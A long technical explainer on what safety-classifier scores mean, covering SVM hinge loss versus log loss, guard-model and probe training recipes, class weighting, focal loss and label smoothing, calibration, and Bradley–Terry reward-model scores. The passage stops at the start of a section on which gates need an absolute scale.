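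*Sparseness of Support Vector Machines* (Steinwart, 2003) proves the convergence result. It requires a kernel flexible enough to approximate any continuous function, and a penalty that shrinks toward zero as the data grow, but not too quickly. The scores then approach 1 or −1 for inputs whose true probability isn't 0, 0.5 or 1. More examples and a more flexible classifier therefore bring an SVM's scores closer to a bare yes or no, whereas with log loss they bring the scores closer to the true probabilities.

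The convergence is never complete on a real training set. Steinwart's conference paper, also called *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines*, describes "a kind of paradox" in which the scores converge to 1 and −1, but for any given classifier only a tiny fraction of inputs have scores extremely close to either value. The scores therefore still vary, and the theorem doesn't establish whether this variation follows η or merely reflects the kernel, the penalty and the sample.

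### Sparseness and its price

People accepted this loss of information partly because it made SVMs faster. The score depends only on training examples with nonzero weight in the sum, which are called support vectors. A classifier with few support vectors is called sparse, and it needs fewer similarity calculations for each new input.

Hinge loss leads to sparseness because some training examples can have zero weight. In the earlier example of 100 identical requests, 70 of them harmful, the 30 harmless requests pull the score down at full weight, and 30 of the harmful ones are enough to balance them. The other 40 harmful requests can have zero weight, so about 60 of the 100 are support vectors. With 99 harmful requests and one harmless one, only about two are support vectors. The share is 2 × min(η, 1 − η), or twice the error rate of the best possible decision. This argument is rough, but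 Steinwart proved that, under suitable conditions, the overall share of support vectors converges to twice the lowest possible error rate. For squared hinge loss, the limit is the share of inputs whose label is uncertain, with η strictly between 0 and 1, and for squared loss it is 100%.

The examples that drop out of the solution are those that would distinguish 70% from 99%. Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, found an exact trade-off between keeping sparseness and recovering probabilities for a family of losses that includes mixtures of hinge and squared hinge loss.

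One of their examples is a mixture of two-thirds hinge loss and one-third squared hinge loss, which has a less sharp kink. When the probability η is between 25% and 75%, the best score is 4η − 2, so η can be recovered from it. For example, an input with η = 0.6 has a best score of 0.4. Above 75% the best score stays at 1, and below 25% it stays at −1. Every training example becomes a support vector in the range where η can be recovered. Outside that range, the share of examples that are support vectors falls steadily to zero as the label becomes more certain.

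The next table applies their formula to a training set in which the true probability is close to 2% for 90% of the examples and close to 70% for the other 10%.

| Loss | Probabilities that can be recovered | Support vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | none | 9.6% |
| 2/3 hinge, 1/3 squared hinge | 25% to 75% | 17.2% |
| 18% hinge, 82% squared hinge | 5% to 95% | 46% |
| Squared hinge | all | 100% |

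With 100,000 training examples, the SVM trained with hinge loss would need about 9,600 similarity calculations per input, and the one trained with squared hinge loss would need 100,000.

Bartlett and Tewari suggest that a range such as 5% to 95% might be enough, because exact estimates above 95% may not be crucial to the prediction task. For safety classifiers, however, estimates below 5% matter, because the difference between 0.1% and 4% can decide whether a request goes to a reviewer. Their results show that a margin-based loss that can recover a probability of 2% must give up sparseness everywhere from 2% to 98%, because it treats the two labels symmetrically. Giving up accuracy in the middle of the range, where a team might not need it, doesn't restore any sparseness.

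The benefit of sparseness depends on the type of classifier. Steinwart notes that when the scores come from a limited number of features, the sum over support vectors can be simplified to have no more terms than there are features. A linear SVM needs just one weight per feature, however many support vectors it has. Hinge loss therefore doesn't speed up scoring for a linear classifier that uses a language model's internal features, so sparseness is not a reason to choose it there.

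### Why real SVM scores still rank inputs

Practitioners often find that SVM scores rank inputs well, which seems to contradict the theory. Kotłowski and Dembczyński ran two experiments that help to explain this. In each, they trained a classifier with logistic or hinge loss, then used separate data to choose the threshold that maximized either the F1 score or the average of recall and the share of correctly classified negatives.

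The inputs in the first experiment were the numbers from 1 to 25, each with a randomly drawn true probability η, and the classifier could give each number any score. The training set grew from 100 to 10,000 examples, and results were averaged over 100,000 repetitions. As the training set grew, the gap to the best possible result shrank to zero on both measures with logistic loss, but not with hinge loss. The best F1 score usually requires a threshold on η other than 0.5, and the hinge scores preserved only whether η was above or below 0.5, so moving the threshold on the score could not recover the missing information.

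Their second experiment used inputs with two continuous features and allowed only linear scores. A linear function can't jump from −1 to 1, so the SVM couldn't produce the scores that minimise hinge loss. It often learned a function that rose and fell with η, and once the researchers had tuned the threshold, its F1 score came close to the best possible, though logistic regression still did better. The restriction to linear scores had preserved information that hinge loss would otherwise have removed. On two real datasets with linear classifiers, the SVM did better on one and logistic regression on the other, and the differences on these two measures were small.

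This gives some support to using SVM scores for ranking, but the scores can fail when positives are rare. In the same experiment, when one class was much more common than the other, the SVM sometimes set all its feature weights to zero and gave every input the same score, so it did no better than guessing on the average of the two rates. The researchers point out that the constant score did minimise the loss, so this was not a software fault.

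If some requests to a safety classifier have a 2% chance of harm, others have a 40% chance, and none is above 50%, the best score under hinge loss is −1 for all of them. A classifier that gives every request −1 therefore achieves the lowest possible expected loss without ranking the requests at all. Under logistic loss, the best scores would be −3.89 for the 2% requests and −0.41 for the 40% requests, which rank them correctly and determine their probabilities.

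### Intervals in place of probabilities

In *A Probabilistic Interpretation of SVMs with an Application to Unbalanced Classification*, Grandvalet, Mariéthoz and Bengio tried to get probabilities out of SVM scores by treating hinge loss as a kind of log loss. If hinge loss were log loss, raising 2 to the power of minus the loss would give the probability assigned to each label, and the two probabilities would add up to 1. In general they don't. At a score of 0.5, for example, the loss is 0.5 for a harmful input and 1.5 for a harmless one, which gives 0.71 and 0.35, a total of 1.06.

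Their solution was to treat the numbers as bounds. The number for the harmful label is the highest probability of harm compatible with the score, and the number for the harmless label is the highest compatible probability of no harm. For a score v, the probability of harm then lies between

1 − 2^(−max(0, 1 + v)) and 2^(−max(0, 1 − v)).

| Score | Lowest probability of harm | Highest probability of harm |
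|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | 12.5% |
| −1 | 0% | 25% |
| −0.5 | 29% | 35% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 71% |
| 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 100% |

These are the narrowest intervals that their approach allows. They are narrow near a score of 0 and widest at 1 and −1, where most scores go as the data grow. An upper bound below 1% would require a score below about −5.6, but moving a score below −1 does not reduce an SVM's hinge loss.

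The derivation at the start of this section shows a more serious problem, that the interval can miss the true probability even when the SVM has found the ideal score. For an input with a true probability of 51%, the best score is 1, but the interval for a score of 1 begins at 75%. The interval is a set of probabilities compatible with one reading of the loss, and users shouldn't treat it as a confidence interval.

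Grandvalet and colleagues are cautious about picking a single probability from within each interval, noting that any such choice is arbitrary and may be correct in the limit only at a score of 0. Platt scaling, the best-known way of getting single probabilities from SVM scores, instead fits a curve to labelled examples after training.

### Bracketing the probability with many SVMs

An SVM can test thresholds other than 0.5 if the two kinds of error have different weights during training. Multiply the hinge loss on harmful examples by 1 − π and the loss on harmless examples by π, where π is a number between 0 and 1 (not the base rate, for which the previous section used the same letter). For scores between −1 and 1, the expected loss is

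(1 − π)η(1 − v) + π(1 − η)(1 + v).

This is again a straight line, with slope π − η. The best score is therefore 1 when η is above π and −1 when η is below π. An ordinary SVM has π = 0.5. Setting π to 0.05 produces an SVM that tests whether the chance of harm is above 5%.

Grandvalet and colleagues compared ordinary and weighted SVMs at identifying a rare type of tree cover in forest data, training on 1,000 positive and 10,000 negative examples. When they counted a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the right threshold at a probability of about 1%, the ordinary SVM had an average penalty of 1.664 per test example. The penalty fell to 0.406 when they used the test labels to pick the best threshold. Weighted SVMs reached 0.291 with a threshold chosen on separate data. Moving the threshold therefore closed most of the gap between the two kinds of SVM, but the ordinary SVM's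 scores didn't contain the information needed to close the rest.

In *Probability estimation for large-margin classifiers*, Wang, Shen and Liu (2008) use the weighting to estimate η itself. They train a series of SVMs with different weights and look for where the answer changes from yes to no. Suppose six SVMs have each found the best score for the vaccine question from the beginning, where the chance of harm is 3%.

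| Threshold tested, π | Weight of a harmful example relative to a harmless one | Slope, π − η | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | −0.02 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 49 | −0.01 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.02 | −1 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.07 | −1 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.17 | −1 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.47 | −1 |

The answer changes between 0.02 and 0.05, so η lies in that range, and the midpoint gives an estimate of 3.5%. An ordinary SVM would have given only the last row. The spacing of the thresholds limits the precision, and a team would have to train 49 SVMs with evenly spaced thresholds to get within one percentage point over the whole scale.

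Real SVMs make mistakes, and because each one is trained separately, their answers can contradict each other. One might put η above 0.10 while another puts it below 0.05. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method then averages the lowest threshold with a "no" and the highest threshold with a "yes". This always produces an estimate, but a single mistaken "yes" at a high threshold can move it a long way. The risk is considerable for rare harms, because the SVMs that test very low thresholds depend heavily on a few harmful examples, each with a very large weight.

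The method therefore recovers probabilities by training with hinge loss once for each threshold, whereas a strictly proper loss covers all the thresholds in a single training run. Duarte Silva's *Probabilistic Vector Machines* compares a multiclass version of the method with several others on simulated data, where the true probabilities are known. In a three-class problem that met the assumptions of logistic regression, the new method's average squared error was about 1.6 times that of logistic regression. In another that grossly violated those assumptions, its error was 38% of logistic regression's.

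That second result is good evidence that weighted SVMs can produce usable probabilities, but weaker evidence for hinge loss. The SVMs used a flexible kernel, while the logistic regression was linear. None of the methods compared combined the same kernel with log loss, so the advantage may have come from the kernel. In the simulations, a competing method built from weighted SVMs sometimes assigned a probability of exactly zero to a class that could occur, which made its expected log loss infinite.

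## Finding out what a safety classifier was trained to report

Most people who rely on a safety classifier did not train it. To find out what its score means, they have to use a paper or model card to work out how it was trained, which takes four steps.

1. Find the loss. Log loss leaves a probability to recover, and hinge loss does not.
2. Find the link, the formula that converts the model's raw output into the published score.
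3. Check whether the developers changed the mix of harmful and harmless examples or gave some examples extra weight. If they did, the score describes the altered mix and not real traffic.
4. Look for later changes to the score, such as averaging it with another classifier's score or taking the highest value in a conversation.

The answers give the meaning the score would have if training had reached its ideal minimum, which it often doesn't.

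### Guard models

A guard model is a language model, so it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers fine-tune it on prompts followed by the correct verdict. In *DecipherGuard* (2025), for example, the target output is a jailbreak prompt followed by the single token "unsafe", and training minimises log loss on each token.

Liu and colleagues calculated their guard models' scores from the raw outputs, or logits, of the two verdict tokens alone:

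p = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_unsafe) + e^(z_safe)) = 1/(1 + e^(−(z_unsafe − z_safe))).

This is the logistic link, with the difference between the two logits as the raw score.

Dividing the probability of "unsafe" by the combined probability of "unsafe" and "safe" discards the probability that the model gave to all other tokens. If "unsafe" gets 6%, "safe" gets 2% and other tokens get the remaining 92%, the score is 0.75, the same as if "unsafe" got 75% and "safe" got 25%.

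Some guards have more than two verdicts. Qwen3Guard has a third, "Controversial", and *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) uses the probabilities of all three. Suppose they are 20% safe, 50% controversial and 30% unsafe. The chance of harm is 30% if "Controversial" stays a separate class, 60% if the user drops it and rescales the other two to sum to 100%, and 80% if it counts as harmful.

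That paper also fine-tunes Qwen3Guard with an extra penalty when its probabilities on harmless examples move away from the original guard's. The penalty keeps scores on harmless examples low, but it also means that the score with the lowest expected loss is no longer the true probability of harm. In a version with only two verdicts, if the true chance of harm is 30% and the original guard gave 10%, the score with the lowest expected loss is about 20%.

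When a guard writes out its reasoning before the verdict, its scores are harder to interpret. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were at zero or one. A likely reason is that the verdict token's probability depends on the reasoning before it, which usually already contains the conclusion. The uncertainty is then in which reasoning the model writes. If the reasoning were sampled ten times and three of the verdicts were "unsafe", that would suggest a score of 0.3, but any single run would give a score near 0 or 1.

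*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, which uses a different raw score. It estimates the log-likelihood of the text given the label "unsafe" and given the label "safe", and treats the difference as a logit. By Bayes' rule, that difference equals the log-odds of harm only when the two labels are equally common. They were equally common in its 40,000 training examples, so the score applies to traffic that is half harmful.

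### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations as the model processes text. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trains a small neural network with log loss on the 4,096 activations at the last token of a prompt to Llama 3.1 8B. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) fit a simpler probe, a logistic regression on the last token's activations at one layer. Both probes are trained to report a probability, although Wu and Wei also penalise large weights, which tends to pull scores towards 0.5.

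Their second design scores every token and takes the highest smoothed score as the score for the whole text. Even if each token's score were calibrated, the maximum wouldn't be, because a longer text has more chances of a stray high score. If each of 100 stretches of a harmless conversation had an independent 0.1% chance of scoring above 0.9, about 10% of such conversations would score above 0.9. Wu and Wei measured only how well their probes rank inputs, so their results don't show how large this effect is.

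The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* are also trained with log loss, but it is weighted in a way that changes what a token's score means. Each training label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score the exchange as it unfolds. If a harmless opening leads to a harmful ending in half of the examples, ordinary log loss would push the score for the opening to 0.5. That is the correct probability of a harmful ending, but Anthropic wanted the score to stay low until harm appears.

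It therefore multiplied each token's loss by a weight proportional to e^z, where z is the probe's smoothed logit for that token. Consider two tokens in an exchange labeled harmful, one with a logit of 0 and the other with a logit of −5. Their unweighted losses are 0.69 and 5.0. The second token's weight is 0.0067 times the first's, so if the first keeps its loss of 0.69, the second's falls to 0.034. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening of a harmful exchange a very low score with almost no penalty. As a result, the score no longer estimates how the exchange will end, and no formula can recover that estimate from it.

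For exchanges that the probe escalates, the deployed system adds 55% of the probe's logit to 45% of a second classifier's, so two scores of 0.9 combine to 0.9. If both classifiers were calibrated on traffic that was half harmful, and their scores were independent within the harmful and harmless classes, the correct probability of harm would be 98.8%, because the odds of 9 to 1 would multiply to 81 to 1. The researchers chose the weights to catch jailbreaks. They also write that they "calibrated" classifiers to a 0.1% refusal rate on a public set of chats, meaning that they moved the threshold until 0.1% of the chats were refused.

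### Moderation services

A customer of a commercial moderation service usually can't complete even the first step. Liu and colleagues excluded such services from their tests of guard models because the services are black boxes whose scores can't simply be interpreted as probabilities. A score between 0 and 1 may come from a logistic link, a rescaled ranking or an average of several models. Until someone has checked the scores against labelled examples, it is safe to assume only that a higher score means harm is more likely.

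### Margin and energy terms

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of small classifiers that detect jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, describes the training loss as log loss plus a penalty based on energy. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the original version of this penalty to help classifiers recognise inputs unlike their training data.

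For a classifier with two logits, f₁ and f₂, the energy is E = −log(e^(f₁) + e^(f₂)). It falls when the logits rise together. The original loss adds two squared hinge terms to log loss:

max(0, E(familiar input) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(outlier))².

They push the energy of familiar inputs below m_in and that of outliers above m_out. This can leave the class probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the logits. Logits of 3 and 1 give the first class a probability of 88% and an energy of −3.13. Adding 5 to both lowers the energy to −8.13 and leaves the probability at 88%. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that at the ideal minimum, the class probabilities are those of an ordinary classifier trained with log loss.

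Because the hinge is squared there, you can recover a probability from the energy, as you can from margins. The energy that minimizes the expected loss is p × m_in + (1 − p) × m_out, where p is the chance, under the training mix, that the input is a familiar one. With m_in at −20 and m_out at −5, an energy of −17 corresponds to an 80% chance that the input is familiar.

Meta added a penalty to the loss for "large negative energy" on benign prompts, but the model card doesn't give its formula. If the penalty uses the energy of both logits, a flexible enough model can satisfy it by lowering both equally, and the score keeps its meaning. If it uses the benign logit alone, it will push benign prompts' scores towards "malicious". At a 1% false-positive rate, recall rose from 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard to 97.5% for the larger new model. Meta credits the loss, though it also expanded the training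 data and changed how the model splits text into tokens. The gain is in ranking, and the card has no calibration figures. *Prompt Guard*, the documentation for a Mozilla library that runs these models, nevertheless describes their score as "the malicious probability".

AlignTree (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2025) is a current system that does use hinge loss. It trains a separate SVM for each layer of a language model at eight token positions, and keeps the most accurate ones, half as many as there are layers. Platt scaling converts each SVM's score to a probability. A random forest, which is a collection of small decision trees, then combines these probabilities with measurements of how strongly the activations point towards refusal. The operator compares the forest's output with a threshold, so the usual objection to raw SVM scores doesn't apply to it directly.

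Hinge-type losses now look rare in safety classifiers. Most recent guards and probes minimise some form of log loss, though AlignTree and Prompt Guard 2 are exceptions of different kinds. This evidence comes from about a dozen published training recipes rather than a full survey, and companies keep many recipes private.

### Class weights and resampling

Harmful examples are usually scarce, so developers often make each one count for more. Suppose they multiply the log loss on harmful examples by w. For an input with true probability η and stated probability q, the expected loss becomes

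−wη log q − (1 − η) log(1 − q).

Setting its slope to zero gives wη/q = (1 − η)/(1 − q), which rearranges to

q/(1 − q) = w × η/(1 − η).

The left side is the classifier's output expressed as odds, and the fraction on the right is the true odds. The weight multiplies the true odds by w, so dividing the output odds by w recovers them. The table uses w = 10.

| True probability | True odds | Odds × 10 | Best score |
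|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3% | 0.031 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 9.1% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |

The vaccine question, with its 3% chance of harm, gets a score of 0.24. Dividing a score's odds by 10 converts it back to a probability. For example, a score of 0.8 has odds of 4, which become 0.4, and 0.4/1.4 is a probability of 29%. On the logit scale, this means subtracting log 10, or about 2.3. The correction works for any strictly proper loss. With hinge loss, the weight only moves the cut-off that the classifier learns, here from 50% to 9.1%.

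Repeating harmful examples has the same effect as weighting them. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five safety classifiers on prompts and responses of which only 3.7% were harmful. They tried six ways of handling the imbalance and chose the best for each classifier by recall and F1, neither of which measures whether scores are probabilities. Llama Guard 3 got a weighted loss, WildGuard and Prompt Guard 2 got repeated harmful examples, a classifier called LAYA got focal loss, and a DeBERTa model got plain log loss. Repetition raised the harmful share to 20%, which multiplies the odds by about 6.5, so a score of 0.5 from WildGuard would correspond to a 13% probability of harm, while the same score from the DeBERTa model would correspond to 50%. They set a separate threshold for each classifier,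 which is the right way to use scores on different scales.

Weights can also depend on position. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard that labels each token of a response, with extra weight in training on tokens within 16 places of the point where a response turns harmful. These tokens have a weight of 5 in the first phase of training and 3 in the second, while tokens in wholly safe responses keep a weight of 1. If borderline text is unsafe 20% of the time, always just after such a turning point, and otherwise appears in wholly safe responses, a weight of 3 would raise its best score from 20% to 43%. Elsewhere in a response the weights may cancel out, so one correction won't fit the whole text.

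Dividing the odds works only if the developers drew examples at random within each class. Half of Wu and Wei's training data is harmful, so for traffic that is 1% harmful, the odds would be divided by 99 and a score of 0.9 would become 8%. But their harmless examples were written to be near-copies of the harmful ones. For example, one harmful request asks which printer makes passable twenty pound notes, and its harmless counterpart asks about stage money. Ordinary traffic contains few such near-copies, so 8% could be far off. *DARWIN* (2026) has a similar problem. It trains its guard with plain log loss, but partly on prompts that an attacking program has disguised to fool the guard, and no single weight accounts for that change in the mix.

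### Focal loss and label smoothing

Focal loss multiplies the log loss on each example by (1 − the probability given to the correct label)^γ. With γ = 2, a common setting, an example that the classifier gets right with 90% probability counts for a hundredth of its usual loss, and one at 50% counts for a quarter. Training then concentrates on hard examples, but the loss is no longer proper. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives the true probability behind a score q:

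η = A(1 − q)/(A(q) + A(1 − q)), where A(q) = (1 − q)²/q − 2(1 − q) log q.

Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with softer targets, such as 0.95 and 0.05. With these targets, the best score is 0.05 + 0.9η, which lies between 0.05 and 0.95. Subtracting 0.05 from that score and dividing by 0.9 recovers η.

| Score | Plain log loss | Harmful weight 10 | Label smoothing | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
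| 0.1 | 10% | 1.1% | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 2.4% | 17% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 9.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 29% | 83% | 97.6% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 47% | 94% | 99.7% |

All these changes preserve the order of the inputs when the loss is fully minimized, and anyone who knows the settings can reverse them. For rare harms, though, the reversal is sensitive to small errors in the score. Under label smoothing, for example, true probabilities of 0.1% and 1% give scores of 0.051 and 0.059, which are close enough for such an error to hide the difference.

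The effect of a related training method is harder to reverse. Some developers train classifiers to give every class equal probability on outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows that this also pulls scores towards equal probabilities, by an amount that depends on how likely the input is to be an outlier. For example, if a two-class classifier receives an input that has a 50% chance of being an outlier, and a 2% chance of being harmful if it isn't one, the harm score is 0.26. The user would need to know the 50% to recover the 2%.

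### Why a strictly proper loss is not enough

Logistic regression doesn't always give well-calibrated predictions, as *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows with a counterexample. The user guide for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, claimed that it does so by default because it minimises log loss. In the counterexample, half the inputs are labelled negative, with a single feature x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are labelled positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of a positive label is 0% when x is below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1.

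Logistic regression can't represent these steps because its curve rises smoothly. The best fit is about 1/(1 + e^(−1.45x)). Only half of the inputs that score 0.75 are positive, while all of those that score 0.9 are. Logistic regression could have output 0.5 for every input, which would be calibrated but would have a higher log loss. Linear probes have the same form, so log loss alone doesn't guarantee that their scores are calibrated.

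Overfitting can make the confidence scores of a classifier inaccurate when it is flexible enough to fit any curve. Suppose a network classifies every training example correctly with a margin of 3, which corresponds to 95% confidence. Doubling all its logits cuts the training loss from 0.049 to 0.002, so training increases the logits. Suppose also that the network is right on 95% of new inputs, with a margin of 3 when right and −3 when wrong. Its confidence is therefore accurate before the doubling. Doubling the logits raises its confidence to 99.8% and its loss on new inputs from 0.20 to 0.30, while its accuracy stays at 95%.

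Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the image classifiers of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike the much smaller networks before them. Błasiok and colleagues attribute the poor calibration to training that fitted small datasets exactly, and point out that many newer networks, trained on far more data, are well calibrated without any correction.

Their paper also states that a classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its scores would lower its expected loss, for any strictly proper loss. For example, if half the inputs that score 0.75 are positive, changing their score to 0.5 lowers the loss, but if three-quarters are positive, 0.75 is already the best score. The condition applies to expected loss on new inputs, so a perfect fit to the training set doesn't prove that a classifier is calibrated.

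For practical use, the researchers allow only gentle remappings, in which the adjustment changes no faster than the score. They measure miscalibration by the strongest correlation between the classifier's errors and any gently varying function of its score. They prove that the square of this measure is at most the amount by which the best gentle remapping could reduce the Brier score. If that reduction is at most 0.0001, the measure is at most 0.01.

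Unlike a logistic regression, a deep network can imitate such a remapping with a few extra layers, so the remapping should add little after long training on plentiful data. But guard models are large networks fine-tuned on fairly little data. LLaDA-Guard had 40,000 examples, and Mishra and colleagues had about 1,100 harmful ones. This resembles the older image classifiers' situation and may partly explain why so many guards are overconfident.

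Some developers add a term to the loss to counter this. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a term that compares the guard's confidence on a case with the average probability it gave the correct label when shown that case in several formats. The term penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, on the grounds that human reviewers can handle a guard that is too cautious. This should help with a guard that changes its verdict with the format. But the target comes from the guard's own probabilities on training cases. A guard that has memorised those cases will give the correct label a probability of nearly 100% in every format, so the term will correct nothing.

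## Reward-model scores and their use as gates

Reward models usually learn from comparisons in which an annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, whereas guard models learn from examples labelled safe or unsafe. The usual loss is again log loss, but it only gives a probability for the difference between two rewards, and many gates use a single reward at a time.

### The Bradley–Terry model

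Write r(a) for the reward of response a to a given prompt, and σ(z) for the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that

P(an annotator prefers a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)).

The training loss for a pair is the negative log of the probability this formula assigns to the annotator's choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The earlier results for log loss therefore apply, with the difference in place of the score. If 70% of annotators prefer a, the expected loss is lowest at a difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which σ converts back to 70%.

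Adding a constant c to both rewards changes nothing, because (r(a) + c) − (r(b) + c) = r(a) − r(b). *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains when comparisons determine a set of scores, using a graph in which a line joins any two items that someone has compared. If the graph is connected, fixing one constant fixes every score. In reward-model data, annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the graph has a separate piece for each prompt, and a different constant can be added to the scores in each piece.

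In the opening painkiller example, two of the eight answers passed a cut-off of 1.5, and the best had a reward of 2.3. A model that rated all eight exactly one point lower would have the same training loss, but none would pass. Applying σ to the best answer's reward gives 91% under the first model and 79% under the second. Each figure is the modelled probability that an annotator would prefer this answer to a hypothetical one with a reward of zero, but the quality of that hypothetical answer is unspecified.

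Nor is a preference a judgement about harm. A difference of 0.85 can separate two harmless replies or two workable recipes for a poison.

Even the difference is a good estimate only if the model's assumptions hold. If 70% of annotators prefer a to b and 70% prefer b to c, the two reward differences add up to 1.69, so the model predicts that 84% prefer a to c. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that human preferences aren't always transitive, and in that case no set of rewards can match all three rates.

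### What margins do to the difference

Some developers change the loss to push the two rewards further apart. If d is the reward for a minus the reward for b, a pairwise hinge loss with margin δ is max(0, δ − d) when the annotator picks a and max(0, δ + d) when the annotator picks b. As with single scores, the expected loss is linear in d between −δ and δ, so the best difference is δ whenever the share of annotators who prefer a is above one half. With δ = 1, preference rates of 51% and 99% both lead to a difference of 1, which σ would convert to 73%.

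*SLiC-HF* (2023) uses this loss to fine-tune the chatbot itself, with d as the difference between the log-likelihoods that the chatbot assigns to the two responses. The full formula, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives, has a second term that keeps the chatbot likely to produce a reference response, so the differences it learns won't be exactly δ. The C in the name stands for "calibration", which here means making the order of the responses' likelihoods match people's preferences. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) applied a pairwise hinge loss to actual reward scores, as one of several attempts to improve on the Bradley–Terry loss.

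Another option is to put a margin m inside the logistic loss, which becomes −log σ(d − m). With m = 1, this is the smoothed hinge loss discussed earlier, at a temperature of 1. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = (1 + e^(d − m)) / (1 + e^(−d − m)).

The table gives the best difference for three preference rates, followed in brackets by the percentage that σ would return.

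| True preference rate | No margin | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 (60%) | 0.73 (68%) | 2.32 (91%) |
| 70% | 0.85 (70%) | 1.43 (81%) | 3.29 (96%) |
| 90% | 2.20 (90%) | 3.10 (96%) | 5.08 (99.4%) |

Anyone who knows the margin can correct for the exaggeration. Putting d = 1.43 and m = 1 into the formula gives odds of 2.33, or a probability of 70%.

The margin can differ from pair to pair. For its 2023 reward models, Meta asked annotators how much better the preferred response was, and used larger margins for stronger preferences. *Llama 2* (2023) compares two sets of margins, one from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. A new pair has no annotator rating, so the user doesn't know which margin to put into the formula. Under the larger set, a difference of 2.32 could correspond to a preference rate of 91%, 82%, 70% or 60%, depending on whether similar training pairs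 had a margin of 0, 1, 2 or 3.

Meta found that the margins made the model more accurate on pairs with a clear winner. They also pushed the scores towards two extremes, and larger margins had a stronger effect. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the Llama 3 team dropped the margin because its benefit diminished after scaling. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) still uses a margin but adapts it to each pair, because the plain loss treats all pairs alike, however much the responses differ in quality.

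### How well the differences match annotators' choices

As with guard models, a team still has to check a reward model's probabilities against what people choose. Most studies of reward models report the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies across bins of predictions.

*RewardUQ* (2026) trained reward models on about 62,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better response. The expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.1 for the two model sizes it examined closely. The smaller model mostly gave probabilities near 50%, and was slightly overconfident when its probabilities were further from 50%. Ordinary reward models are probably less well calibrated than these, because *RewardUQ* discarded any training settings with an ECE above 0.05 on its validation data.

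In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model on one preference dataset and tested it on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The model picked the preferred response in 60.9% of pairs, which is better than chance, but its Brier score was 0.267, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving a probability of 50%.

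Their experiments also show the effect of the labels. Several annotators judged each pair, and the researchers trained some models on the share of votes and others on the majority choice. If seven out of ten annotators prefer a, a majority label treats that preference as certain, and the score difference that minimizes log loss is then infinite. On another dataset, switching from vote shares to majority labels worsened the Brier score on PPE-P from 0.236 to 0.295 but improved it on RewardBench from 0.209 to 0.194, perhaps because more of the pairs there have an obvious winner. Training with log loss recovers the frequency of the labels used, so with majority labels it no longer recovers how often individual annotators prefer a response.

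*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., 2026) examined the Bradley–Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the one correct response from four. Models with a low ECE also tended to be accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety questions and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

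Under the Bradley–Terry model's extension to four responses, the probability that a response with reward r is best is e^r divided by the sum of the four values of e^r. The formula in the paper's appendix uses the rewards in place of the exponentials. This may be shorthand, since a footnote says that such models often output logarithms. If it isn't, adding a constant to all four rewards would change a model's measured calibration without changing its predictions.

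*WildReward* (2026) reports the lowest figure, an ECE of 2.76%, for a reward model trained on how real users reacted to responses. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the score differences on half of the benchmark and measured the ECE on the other half. This is good evidence that score differences can be calibrated for data of the same kind, but it doesn't establish what a single score means.

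The meaning of "calibration" also varies in this literature. *CHARM* (2025) uses the word for correcting a reward model's biases with scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. *InfAlign* (2024) calls a reward model miscalibrated if a response's score differs from its rank among 100 responses to the same prompt.

### Which gates need an absolute scale

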